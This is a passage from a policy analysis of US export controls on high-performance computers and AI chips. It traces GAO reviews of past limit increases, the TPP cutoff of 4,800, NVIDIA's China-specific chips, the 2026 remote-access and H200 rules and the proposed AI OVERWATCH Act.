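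GAO examined the reports that accompanied the increases of July 1999, February 2000, August 2000 and January 2002, and found all of them inadequate. The reports' treatment of availability was their strongest part. GAO agreed in 1999 that computers were becoming faster and easier to obtain, but could not tell whether they had become uncontrollable, because neither the law nor the White House defined the word. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce millions of machines with four or eight processors, but an industry study that the government had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. Three large sellers of eight-processor machines told GAO that customers had to return to the company to add processors, which would give the seller some control.

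GAO asked the Commerce Department to define its terms. In February 2000 the department defined "controllability" in terms of sales volume, processor type and how easily foreign users could assemble the machines. It gave no numbers and left "widely available" undefined. Johnson told the Senate that the government was relying on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, rather than on past sales.

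The increase of January 2002 shows the danger of relying on such forecasts. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report named ten companies whose 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the companies and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, because they saw little software or demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm found that no company had shipped one in the first quarter. Commerce could have carried out a formal study of foreign supply but had not. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

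A forecasting error in this direction is hard to reverse. The limit had already risen to 190,000 MTOPS, and any computer with performance between the old and new limits that reached China or Russia in the meantime would stay there.

The reports contained much less about military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compares the President's August 2000 report with the Stanford study of 1998, on which the Defense Department had relied. The study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the President's report mentioned 22. Defense officials had covered three of the study's ten categories and said they lacked the resources for their own review. Of the 172 applications, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase released to civilian buyers.

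The Defense Department objected that the range of military uses is "almost ubiquitous" and that examples were enough. The objection has some merit, since a complete list would be long and soon out of date. But the department's own figures suggest that the 2002 limit protected very little, because computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of its computing needs.

None of the four reports assessed how the newly released computers would help a particular country's armed forces. The White House argued instead that American security depends on a strong computer industry, although it had more relevant studies available. A June 1998 Department of Energy study had found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. In 2001 the department's nuclear security agency concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000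 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers; the export limit at the end of that year was 85,000 MTOPS.

The government's best defence was that buyers could get round any limit by clustering, or linking many permitted computers to work as one. GAO made this argument itself in 2000. Builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with ordinary parts, two and a half times the new limit, and GAO called the whole control system ineffective. In 2002 the State Department conceded that the President's report had shortcomings but said that clustering made them unimportant. GAO now stressed how hard clusters are to run, and cited a Defense Department finding that they do not match a single large machine.

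The two positions are hard to reconcile. If clusters had already made a limit of 28,000 useless, raising it to 190,000 could do little further harm. Most likely, clusters got around the limit for some work but not all. They handle calculations that split into many separate parts well, but not all problems divide this way, and battlefield systems that need an immediate answer may not be able to use a cluster. A limit on single machines could still restrict those uses, but no President's report identified them.

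The requirement to justify the increases informed Congress but gave it little influence, and the White House reversed none of the increases. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance with the law before any further change, but the web page for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) lists the suggestion as closed and not implemented.

### The industry's case

Computer companies argued that the limits and delays cost them sales without protecting anyone. As McLoughlin and Fergusson explain the argument, if American firms could not sell a machine, a foreign firm would sell a similar one, gain market share and invest the profits in research, shrinking the American lead. Weaker American companies would also weaken the military, which now bought much of its technology from commercial suppliers. Supporters of tighter controls answered that selling advanced technology to countries that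 might spread weapons does not make the United States safer.

The complaint about delay was the more convincing part, because products changed quickly. Motorola rated its G4 at 2,469 MTOPS in October 1999 and expected a 4,630 MTOPS version by July 2000, so a six-month wait used up much of the time between models. The wait also encouraged officials to rely on forecasts, because a new level had to suit the machines on sale when it took effect.

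The evidence for lost sales is weaker. Tier 3 countries took only about 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year. For fiscal year 2004, all licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth $35 million, compared with total American exports of $24 billion in computers and components. These figures show no sign of large losses, though they understate the losses by leaving out customers who never ordered because they did not want to wait for a licence.

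Other governments raised their limits more slowly than the United States. When the United States raised its limit for supercomputers to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan, which had agreed to coordinate such sales, protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000, while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their export controls, stayed at 28,000. GAO observed that this gave American exporters an advantage over foreign competitors. State Department officials feared that it would make it harder to agree on other controls.

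By January 2001 President Clinton favoured ending the computer controls because he saw no meaningful standard on which to base them. He kept them because the 1998 act required it, and advised the next administration to seek the act's repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal, so a president could still raise the limit almost as far as he liked but could not abolish it.

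### Proposals for a written index

Several experts wanted the government to replace these separate decisions with a rule. GAO collected their ideas in 2000 without testing whether they would work. The most detailed proposal came from Sandia National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Every six months, or when a company asked, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to decide which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The licence limit would then be a fixed multiple of the performance of one such processor. To prove that a computer was an ordinary commercial product, its maker would first have to sell a certain number at home, perhaps 100 or 500.

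This would have kept the link to the mass market but replaced forecasts with sales data. It would also have fixed the multiple, so that a change from eight processors to 32 would be noticed. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market. One official rejected the idea because it took no account of national security. That objection applies to any index of this kind, and applied equally to the system the government was already using, because a multiple of an ordinary processor's performance does not measure what a weapons designer needs.

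Another proposal tied the limit to the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers that two universities update twice a year. Exporters would need a licence for any machine fast enough to rank in the top 500, or alternatively the top 250 or top 100. Supporters liked that the ranking used a public test, and they expected fewer sudden jumps because one or two new chips would not change the limit. This is close to a frontier-indexed cutoff, but it uses a rank rather than a share of the best machine's performance.

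An advisory committee to the Commerce Department considered basing the limit on the number of processors. If computers with eight or more needed a licence, the rule would not have to change as chips got faster. But the committee found that the industry could not agree on what a processor was, and that unusually fast single processors would need exceptions. A separate group of officials, companies and academics had recommended in 1997 that the government re-examine any measure every two years.

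GAO also recorded an early proposal for what would now count as a governance feature, a device that exporters would attach to each computer to report back to the United States. Officials and companies doubted that it would work. The buyer would have to cooperate and might tamper with the device, legitimate customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy, and the device could not show what the computer was calculating.

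### A new unit in 2006

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computer performance properly. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory and move data inside the machine. The 1997 group had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Two computers of equal speed could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit, and raising the limit could not correct this.

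Replacing MTOPS took another six years. The Commerce Department convened an expert panel in 2004, the Wassenaar countries approved a new measure in December 2005, and President Bush reported the change to Congress on 3 February 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is expressed in weighted teraflops. It counts the trillions of additions and multiplications a computer can perform each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, receive a higher weight than other processors. The limit for countries such as China, India and Russia changed from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops.

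A change of unit makes it hard to tell whether a limit has gone up. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions since the 2002 increase. At the new limit, 28 of them would need no licence and carry no conditions. The change of unit therefore greatly relaxed the controls on these machines at least, and the President's report to Congress did not mention this.

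GAO could not determine how officials arrived at 0.75 because they had not recorded the steps. The officials had relied partly on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers. Commerce replied that the list's organisers check entries at random, and that Defense had compared the list with its own tests and found consistent results. Neither department could show GAO how many computers it had compared.

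Defense also argued that computers last only three to six years, so many of those exported were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine that is no longer useful to the United States may still have military value for another country. Which side is right depends on whether the rule is meant to keep the United States ahead or to prevent other countries from gaining a particular capability.

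Adjusted peak performance, the unit adopted in 2006, has also become outdated. In January 2005 the fastest supercomputer ran at 92 teraflops before any weighting. A single NVIDIA H200 now reaches 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, and the unit does not count the arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer that gives the chip most of its value for AI.

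## The 4,800 limit for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security has kept its main limit for AI chips at a TPP of 4,800 since October 2022, though it has changed the conditions attached to the limit, the exceptions and the list of countries where it applies. By contrast, its older limit on computer exports has kept rising. That limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006. By the time companies commented on the first AI chip rule, it was 29 and due to rise to 70, according to a comment the agency summarised in 2023.

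### A line just below the A100

In late August 2022 the US government sent letters to NVIDIA and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips for sale, requiring them to get a licence to sell their best products to China. These "is informed" letters bind only the companies that receive them. NVIDIA told investors that its letter covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

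The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 7 October 2022 put numbers on this description. It controlled chips that both had a performance of at least 4,800, in a unit that became TPP a year later, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory. The A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and links that carry 600 gigabytes a second, so the performance limit was 4 percent below the A100 and the link limit was level with it.

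Kendler (2022), in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, said that the measures would apply only to the most advanced chips "that exist today". The A100 was already two years old, and the new H100 had more than three times its TPP. The limit therefore began at about 30 percent of the TPP of NVIDIA's best chip, and it is now 3.4 percent of Rubin's TPP of 140,000.

The government had a reason to let that share fall. Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, said the United States would stop aiming for a "relative" advantage in advanced chips and would seek as large a lead as possible. A frontier-indexed cutoff keeps the permitted chip at a constant share of the best one, which is close to the policy she was abandoning. Under a fixed cutoff, the lead grows every year without any new decision. If the agency had written the 30 percent share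 into the rule, the cutoff would now be about 42,000. Both the H200 and the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, would fall below it. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation that the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to keep out of China.

One commenter also told the Bureau of Industry and Security that China would feel more pressure to find other routes as foreign chips pulled further ahead of the ones it could buy. The agency acknowledged the comment and did not dispute it. It promised to keep reviewing its controls, including numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated", but did not say how often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chips below a TPP of 21,000, but exporters still need a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

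### The condition that designers could avoid

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid it by slowing just the links between chips. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and the same speed in AI arithmetic. The H800 followed in March 2023, with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. Its TPP was still about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but NVIDIA could sell it in China without a licence.

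The link condition made sense because chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and slow links leave them idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data, and the slower links turned out to be only a modest disadvantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks.

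In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on link speed, explaining that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest control.

The agency also added limits on performance density to "preempt future workarounds" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The strictest limit, 5.92, is just below the A100's density of 6.04, which is based on a die area of 826 square millimetres. Even a third of an A100, made as a separate chip, would need a licence, because it would have the same density and its TPP would still be above 1,600.

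Below the strictest tier, the 2023 rule created a second one for weaker data-centre chips, whose exporters have to notify the agency before shipping. For exports to China the two tiers work like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centres | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notification |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Free |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification | Free |
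| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification | Free |
| Any other combination | | Free | Free |

"Free" means free of this control only, since another export rule may still apply.

A fixed density limit also goes out of date, because newer manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre. NVIDIA's L4 is a small server card that draws 72 watts. Its TPP of about 1,920 is well under half the A100's, but its die is only about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.5. That density has put it in the same tier as the H100 since 2023.

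### Gaming cards above the line

NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, less than three weeks before the October 2022 rule. The company's advertised 8-bit speed gives the card a TPP of about 5,285, which is 10 percent above the 4,800 limit. At first, the rule covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, which gaming cards of this generation lack. The 4090 came under the rule when the agency dropped that condition.

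Faster hardware had already pushed a consumer product above the 4,800 limit, but the agency's own amendment removed the condition that had kept the product outside the controls. This differs from the slow drift that critics of fixed cutoffs usually have in mind.

TPP also overstates the 4090's training performance. Much AI training multiplies low-precision numbers but keeps the running totals at 32 bits, which the 4090 does at half its top speed. At that speed its TPP would be about 2,640, but the rule counts the highest figure, so the 4090 is still over the limit.

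The control also covers computers. A commenter asked for an exemption for civilian products that contain a single controlled chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security refused because buyers could then import the chips inside other goods. A gaming computer with a 4090 is therefore covered. The agency said the computer category includes only general-purpose machines, which excludes products such as DNA sequencers and network security appliances.

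NVIDIA has responded with reduced versions for China. The figures below come from its published speeds, converted to TPP.

| Gaming card | Announced | TPP | Relative to 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 2,270 | 47% |
| RTX 4090 | September 2022 | 5,285 | 110% |
| RTX 4090 D, for China | December 2023 | 4,710 | 98% |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,700 | 140% |
| RTX 5090 D, for China | January 2025 | 4,750 | 99% |
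| RTX 5080 | January 2025 | 3,600 | 75% |

The 4090 D has 11 percent less TPP than the card it replaces, and the 5090 D has 29 percent less. Both are just under the limit, so a Chinese customer who moved from one to the other gained almost no TPP. If the limit stays at 4,800, NVIDIA will have to cut more TPP from each new top card.

So far, though, the limit has affected very few consumer products, because only the top model in each of these two generations exceeded it. The next model down, the RTX 5080, has a TPP only about 15 percent higher than the RTX 4080 of late 2022. At that pace, this class of card would reach 4,800 around 2029, whereas it would have reached that level in early 2026 if its TPP had doubled every 2.3 years. Growth has also slowed for the top cards, whose TPP tripled in the four years before the 4090 and then rose 27 percent in a little over two years. One generation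 is weak evidence, but it suggests that gaming cards may be approaching the limit more slowly than AI hardware in general.

### Two exceptions that leave the number alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule exempts chips that their makers have not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau expected ordinary chips to catch up with its limits, and the stated purpose of the exemption is to stop the control from covering more and more of them.

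The exclusion matters most for the density limits. NVIDIA's RTX 4070, a gaming card released in 2023 at $599, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of 6.3. Without the exclusion, it would be in the strictest tier. The RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper card from 2025, has a TPP of about 1,520, and its successor will probably exceed 1,600. The exclusion doesn't cover data-centre chips, so the density limits will apply to more and more small server cards like the L4.

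The test's weakness is that it depends on the product and how the manufacturer presents it. The L4 and the RTX 4070 use the same chip design with different parts switched on, but only the L4 needs a licence for China. A buyer can still put gaming cards in a data centre. They have less memory than data-centre chips and no fast links, which makes them poorly suited to a large training cluster but matters less for running smaller models. The exclusion also sets no limit on how many cards one customer may buy.

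Cards at or above 4,800 depend on a second provision, a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order notifies the agency before the first shipment to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence. One notification covers later shipments under the same order. Sales to military users don't qualify for the exception. The procedure resembles the ten-day notice that computer exporters had to give under the 1998 act.

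This exception has no upper limit on TPP, so a gaming card four times as fast as the 4090 could still use it. But the exception makes planning hard for manufacturers, because the rule doesn't state what level of performance officials will object to, and a company learns whether it may sell a product only after building it and finding a buyer. NVIDIA made the 4090 D and 5090 D, which suggests that it preferred a slower card it could sell freely to a faster one that needed permission.

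In 2023 the agency described the affected products as "a small number of high-end gaming chips", which was still accurate in early 2025. If whole product ranges pass 4,800, that description will be less accurate, and officials will have to examine mass-market orders one at a time. Raising the TPP limit in the exclusion would solve this without exempting any data-centre chips, because the exclusion applies only to chips not meant for data centres. In 2023 the agency asked for comments on how to refine the exclusion.

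### What short notice cost NVIDIA

The number 4,800 has been stable, but manufacturers have had little warning of the changes around it.

| Change | Form | Time before it applied |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 and AMD's best chips, August 2022 | Letters | None |
| First chip limit, October 2022 | Published rule | 14 days |
| Link condition dropped, October 2023 | Published rule | 30 days in the rule; 6 days for NVIDIA's main data-centre chips |
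| NVIDIA's H20, April 2025 | Letter | None |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Published rule | 3 days; 90 days for existing services |

The two figures for 2023 differ because a published effective date may not hold. The agency announced the rule on 17 October and gave companies about a month's notice. On 23 October, the government told NVIDIA that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. NVIDIA had announced the A800 less than a year earlier and the H800 seven months earlier.

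NVIDIA told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was so strong elsewhere. The H800 had slower links but was still one of the fastest chips in the world, and other customers were waiting for hardware. Losing the market in China and the other affected destinations was more serious, because they had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of the company's data-centre revenue. NVIDIA forecast a sharp fall in sales there the following quarter, though it expected growth in other regions to more than make up for it.

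NVIDIA lost much more on the H20, which it had designed for China to stay below every cutoff in the 2023 rule, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. In April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip there, and NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. It had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but was able to reuse some of the materials. The company also said that it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and forecast that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the next. Adding these amounts together would count some losses twice, since the charge partly covers chips that would have produced the lost sales.

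Demand explains much of the difference between the two cases. The A800 and H800 had lost only link speed, while the H20 had lost most of its arithmetic speed. Customers outside China could buy far better chips, so the H20 had few buyers there. Tailoring a product closely to one country's limit therefore exposes the manufacturer to larger losses when the limit changes.

The H20 charge is good evidence about the cost of sudden changes, though it comes from NVIDIA, which bore the cost. It isn't evidence that 4,800 was the wrong number, because the 2025 letter was based on the speed of the chip's memory and links. An index wouldn't have protected NVIDIA either if the government could still send a letter about some other property of the chip. The government can reply that NVIDIA knew the risk, because it had already seen a pair of compliant chips come under control and the agency had said openly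 that it meant to close off workarounds.

### A fixed total for a data centre

None of these limits stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. A commenter pointed this out after the first rule, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was also concerned and was considering what to do. The rule that followed came out in November 2026. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the Bureau, which had set the earlier limits, was not the main author of this one.

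According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

That figure equals 2,500 chips at exactly 4,800 each. It is a fixed cutoff on a sum, so faster chips reach it in smaller numbers:

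| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. One rack has about 10,080,000 TPP, or 84 percent of the total, so a second rack would put the data centre over it. If flagship TPP kept doubling every 1.32 years, a single chip would exceed the total in about 2035. That extrapolates the trend a long way, and much of its latest rise came from 4-bit arithmetic. However, a single rack of next-generation chips could reach the total.

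A provider can cross the licensing threshold without adding chips. Suppose it serves Chinese customers with 500 H100s, which total about 7.9 million TPP. Replacing them one for one with B200s would raise the total to 18 million, and the provider would then need a licence even if its customers stayed the same.

Whether this counts as drift depends on what the rule should prevent. A total of 12,000,000 TPP can perform roughly the same amount of computation whichever chips provide it. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, 758 of them would take about five months to repeat the training of V3. The total should stay where it is if the concern is a model of that kind or a weapons calculation of a given size, but it is already low if the concern is frontier training. 758 chips are less than 0.4 percent of the 200,000 that the Colossus supercomputer had in March 2025. As frontier models require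 more computation, a fixed total will increasingly cover data centres that could never train one.

The total also depends on which sites count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster report that the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This prevents an operator from lowering its total by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. A customer might still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers, much as clusters of permitted machines once got round the limit on computers. That arrangement would suit many separate jobs better than one large training run, which needs fast links between all its chips.

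The rule applies to later changes of use as well as new sales. If a data centre bought its chips to serve other customers and later offers Chinese customers more than the permitted total, that change can require a licence, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. An operator therefore has to track its customers' parent companies and how much computing power those customers use together.

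The same document widened the effect of the 4,800 limit, because the total counts only chips that fall under the existing control and the rule requires licences for those chips in more places. The 2022 limit applied to exports to China. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to many other countries, mostly with a presumption of approval. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and restored the 2023 requirements. It also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies operating there.

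The government issued the rule without asking for comments first (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule appeared for public inspection on 16 November and took effect three days later. Data centres that already provided more than the total have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Companies can send comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster lists the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up sites among the points most worth raising. A provider ordering Rubin racks now has to decide how many to buy before it knows whether the total will change.

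## Limits tied to a date: the H200 rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act

NVIDIA responded to each version of the US chip limits with new products just inside them, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. A condition on the date of first sale makes this harder, because slowing down a new chip doesn't make its release date any earlier. The Commerce Department used such a condition in its January 2026 rule on sales to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which was close to passing Congress in early December 2026, would write a stricter one into law.

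### The January 2026 rule

Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell China a chip above the main limits. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters still need a licence, which officials can refuse.

The rule names two chips as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, a law firm's note to clients, observe that the rule seems narrowly tailored to them. The manufacturers' published speeds bear this out:

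| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Half a B200 (hypothetical) | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

The last row shows why the rule needed a date condition as well as numeric limits. A B200 consists of two dies in one package. If NVIDIA sold a single die separately, it would meet both limits, even though it would belong to the Blackwell generation that the government wanted to keep out of China. The date condition excludes such a chip because the easier treatment applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

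That condition has a weak legal basis. It appears in the rule's summary but not in the regulation itself, which contains only the two performance limits and a list of facts that the exporter must certify. Mortlock and colleagues treat the condition as part of the rule, but an exporter with a newer chip could argue that it isn't, since courts normally give the text of a regulation more weight than its summary.

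One of the required certifications has much the same effect. It limits the total TPP of a chip's exports to China to 50 percent of the total TPP of the same chip sold for use in the United States since its launch. The exporter identifies the chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and power consumption, so a slowed version would presumably count as a different chip. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero. To sell a B200 slowed to half its performance in China, NVIDIA would first have to sell at least twice as many of the slowed chips in the United States, where customers can buy the full version.

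This cap is also the only limit in the rule that changes with the market. If American customers had bought a million H200s, half a million could go to China. The quota stops growing once they switch to newer chips. The fixed ceiling of 21,000 TPP is already far below the best chips. It was 39 percent of the TPP of NVIDIA's B300 in January, and by the autumn it was 15 percent of Rubin's.

An exporter that meets the performance limits must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, welcomed these terms and argued that American demand far exceeded supply, so officials who applied the rule in good faith would not approve any H200 licences. The rule covers only exports from the United States, where a laboratory must test the chips, and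 the government announced a 25 percent tariff on chips imported for this purpose. NVIDIA sold some H200s under licence, but Faisal reports that it had stopped by December.

### Two classes of chip in the Senate bill

The Bureau could withdraw the January rule or raise its limits as quickly as it issued the rule. Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration had upended a bipartisan consensus on keeping the best AI chips from China. On 30 April 2026, three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Republican Jim Banks, introduced a bill that would take part of the decision away from the administration.

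The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456, 2026) divides data-centre chips into two classes. The Bureau may license a "covered" chip only if it sends Congress the application and several certifications at least 30 days beforehand. It must refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. Both rules apply to buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. The State Department could add other countries under a US arms embargo.

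| | Covered: licence possible | Restricted: licence refused |
|---|---|---|
| First marketed by 1 January 2026 | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| | TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 21 or more |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | |
| | Fast memory or links | |
| First marketed later | Only chips with fast memory or links that stay below the limits in the next column | TPP of 4,800 or more |
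| | | TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more |
| | | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more |

An exporter needs a licence to sell an older chip with a TPP of 4,800 and cannot get one for a newer chip with the same TPP. Even without the date limit, the density limit of 21 would block the sale of half a B200, because cutting the chip in two leaves its density unchanged at about 22. The H200 falls under the limit, with a density of about 19.

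"Fast" means at least 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for links, or 1,700 for the two together. This test covers the H20, which is just under the other limits but has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. In April 2025, the government had to send NVIDIA a letter to control that chip.

The bill exempts more gaming cards than the Bureau's rule does. It excludes every chip that its maker has not designed or marketed for data centres, whereas the Bureau's exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800. The bill would therefore not cover the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of 6,700, though its exporter would still have to notify the Bureau under the existing regulation. Fixed cutoffs usually lose credibility as hardware improves and they begin to cover consumer products. The bill avoids this problem because it would exempt faster gaming cards too.

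### Two equal chips, two years apart

Two hypothetical data-centre chips each have a TPP of 15,000, a density of 15 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. Their maker began selling chip A in 2025 and will begin selling chip B in 2027. Under the Senate bill, an exporter could apply to sell chip A to a company in China, but officials would have to refuse chip B. The January rule is less strict about chip B, which would face the old presumption of denial if the summary's date condition holds and case-by-case review if it does not.

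The date affects small chips as well:

| Data-centre chip | First marketed | TPP | Density | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Before 2026 | 15,832 | 19 | Licence possible |
| L4 server card | 2023 | 1,920 | 6.5 | Licence possible |
| New card equal to the L4 | 2027 | 1,920 | 6.5 | Refused |
| New chip equal to the H20 | 2027 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Licence possible |

A new 72-watt server card would be banned outright, while an H200 with eight times its TPP could still get a licence. The H20 is close to the fastest new chip a designer could offer, because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more must keep its performance density below 1.6. That requires a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres, and chipmakers cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres.

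A frontier-indexed cutoff would have the opposite effect. If the January ceiling had been 39 percent of the TPP of the best NVIDIA chip instead of a fixed 21,000, Rubin would have raised it to about 54,400 nine months after the rule came out. That is just above the B300's TPP of 54,000, so the limit on memory bandwidth would have been the only performance limit still excluding the B300. The date test, by contrast, permanently closes the list of eligible chips, so the list can only get shorter, as manufacturers stop making the old models.

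There are two good reasons to treat chips with equal TPP differently. First, the date test stops chipmakers from designing chips to fit the limit. Second, these chips usually differ in ways that TPP doesn't measure. A chip designed in 2027, for example, will probably use less electricity than one from 2025, which matters to anyone filling a data centre.

But for a buyer who needs a certain amount of computation, the two chips are almost equally useful, so there is no reason for a rule meant to deny that computation to allow only one of them. The test also favours established companies. NVIDIA and AMD could apply to sell their fast chips from before 2026, while a start-up whose first data-centre chip appears in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 could not sell it in China.

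A release date is easier to check than Chinese factory output, but it's not always clear. S. 4456 does not define "first marketed for sale". A company may announce a chip, take orders and start shipping in three different years, and it may revise a model without renaming it. The January rule requires exporters to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. Without a similar requirement, the Bureau and the manufacturers would have to work out whether an H200 with different memory is an old chip or a new one.

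### How the numbers could change

The bill does not leave all its numbers to future Congresses. The Bureau could add or change technical limits for either class by publishing a notice, but only after a long wait and with several other parties involved:

1. The Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for winning the AI race with China.
2. At least 24 months pass.
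3. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which Commerce sits with Defense, State and Energy, approves the change by majority vote.
4. At least 30 days before the change takes effect, Commerce consults one committee in each house of Congress and sends them an updated strategy.

The change must also have "no adverse impact" on national security. Read literally, this test would rule out almost any increase, because a faster chip is nearly always of some use to a foreign army. The test may be looser in practice, since presidents kept raising the computer limits despite GAO's objections to their reports. S. 4456 requires no outside audit, and Congress would be consulted but would not vote.

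The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips on the day it became law, and the Bureau would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the strategy reached Congress. The April text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could keep all sales stopped by delaying it. An administration that wanted to sell H200s would have a reason to deliver it early.

If Commerce delivered it in mid-2027, the numbers could first change in mid-2029. At the recent growth rate of flagship TPP, the best chip becomes about 2.9 times as fast in 24 months, so a ceiling of 21,000 would go from 15 percent of Rubin's TPP now to about 5 percent of the best chip's. The bill would allow the cutoff to be changed then, but it doesn't require anyone to review it.

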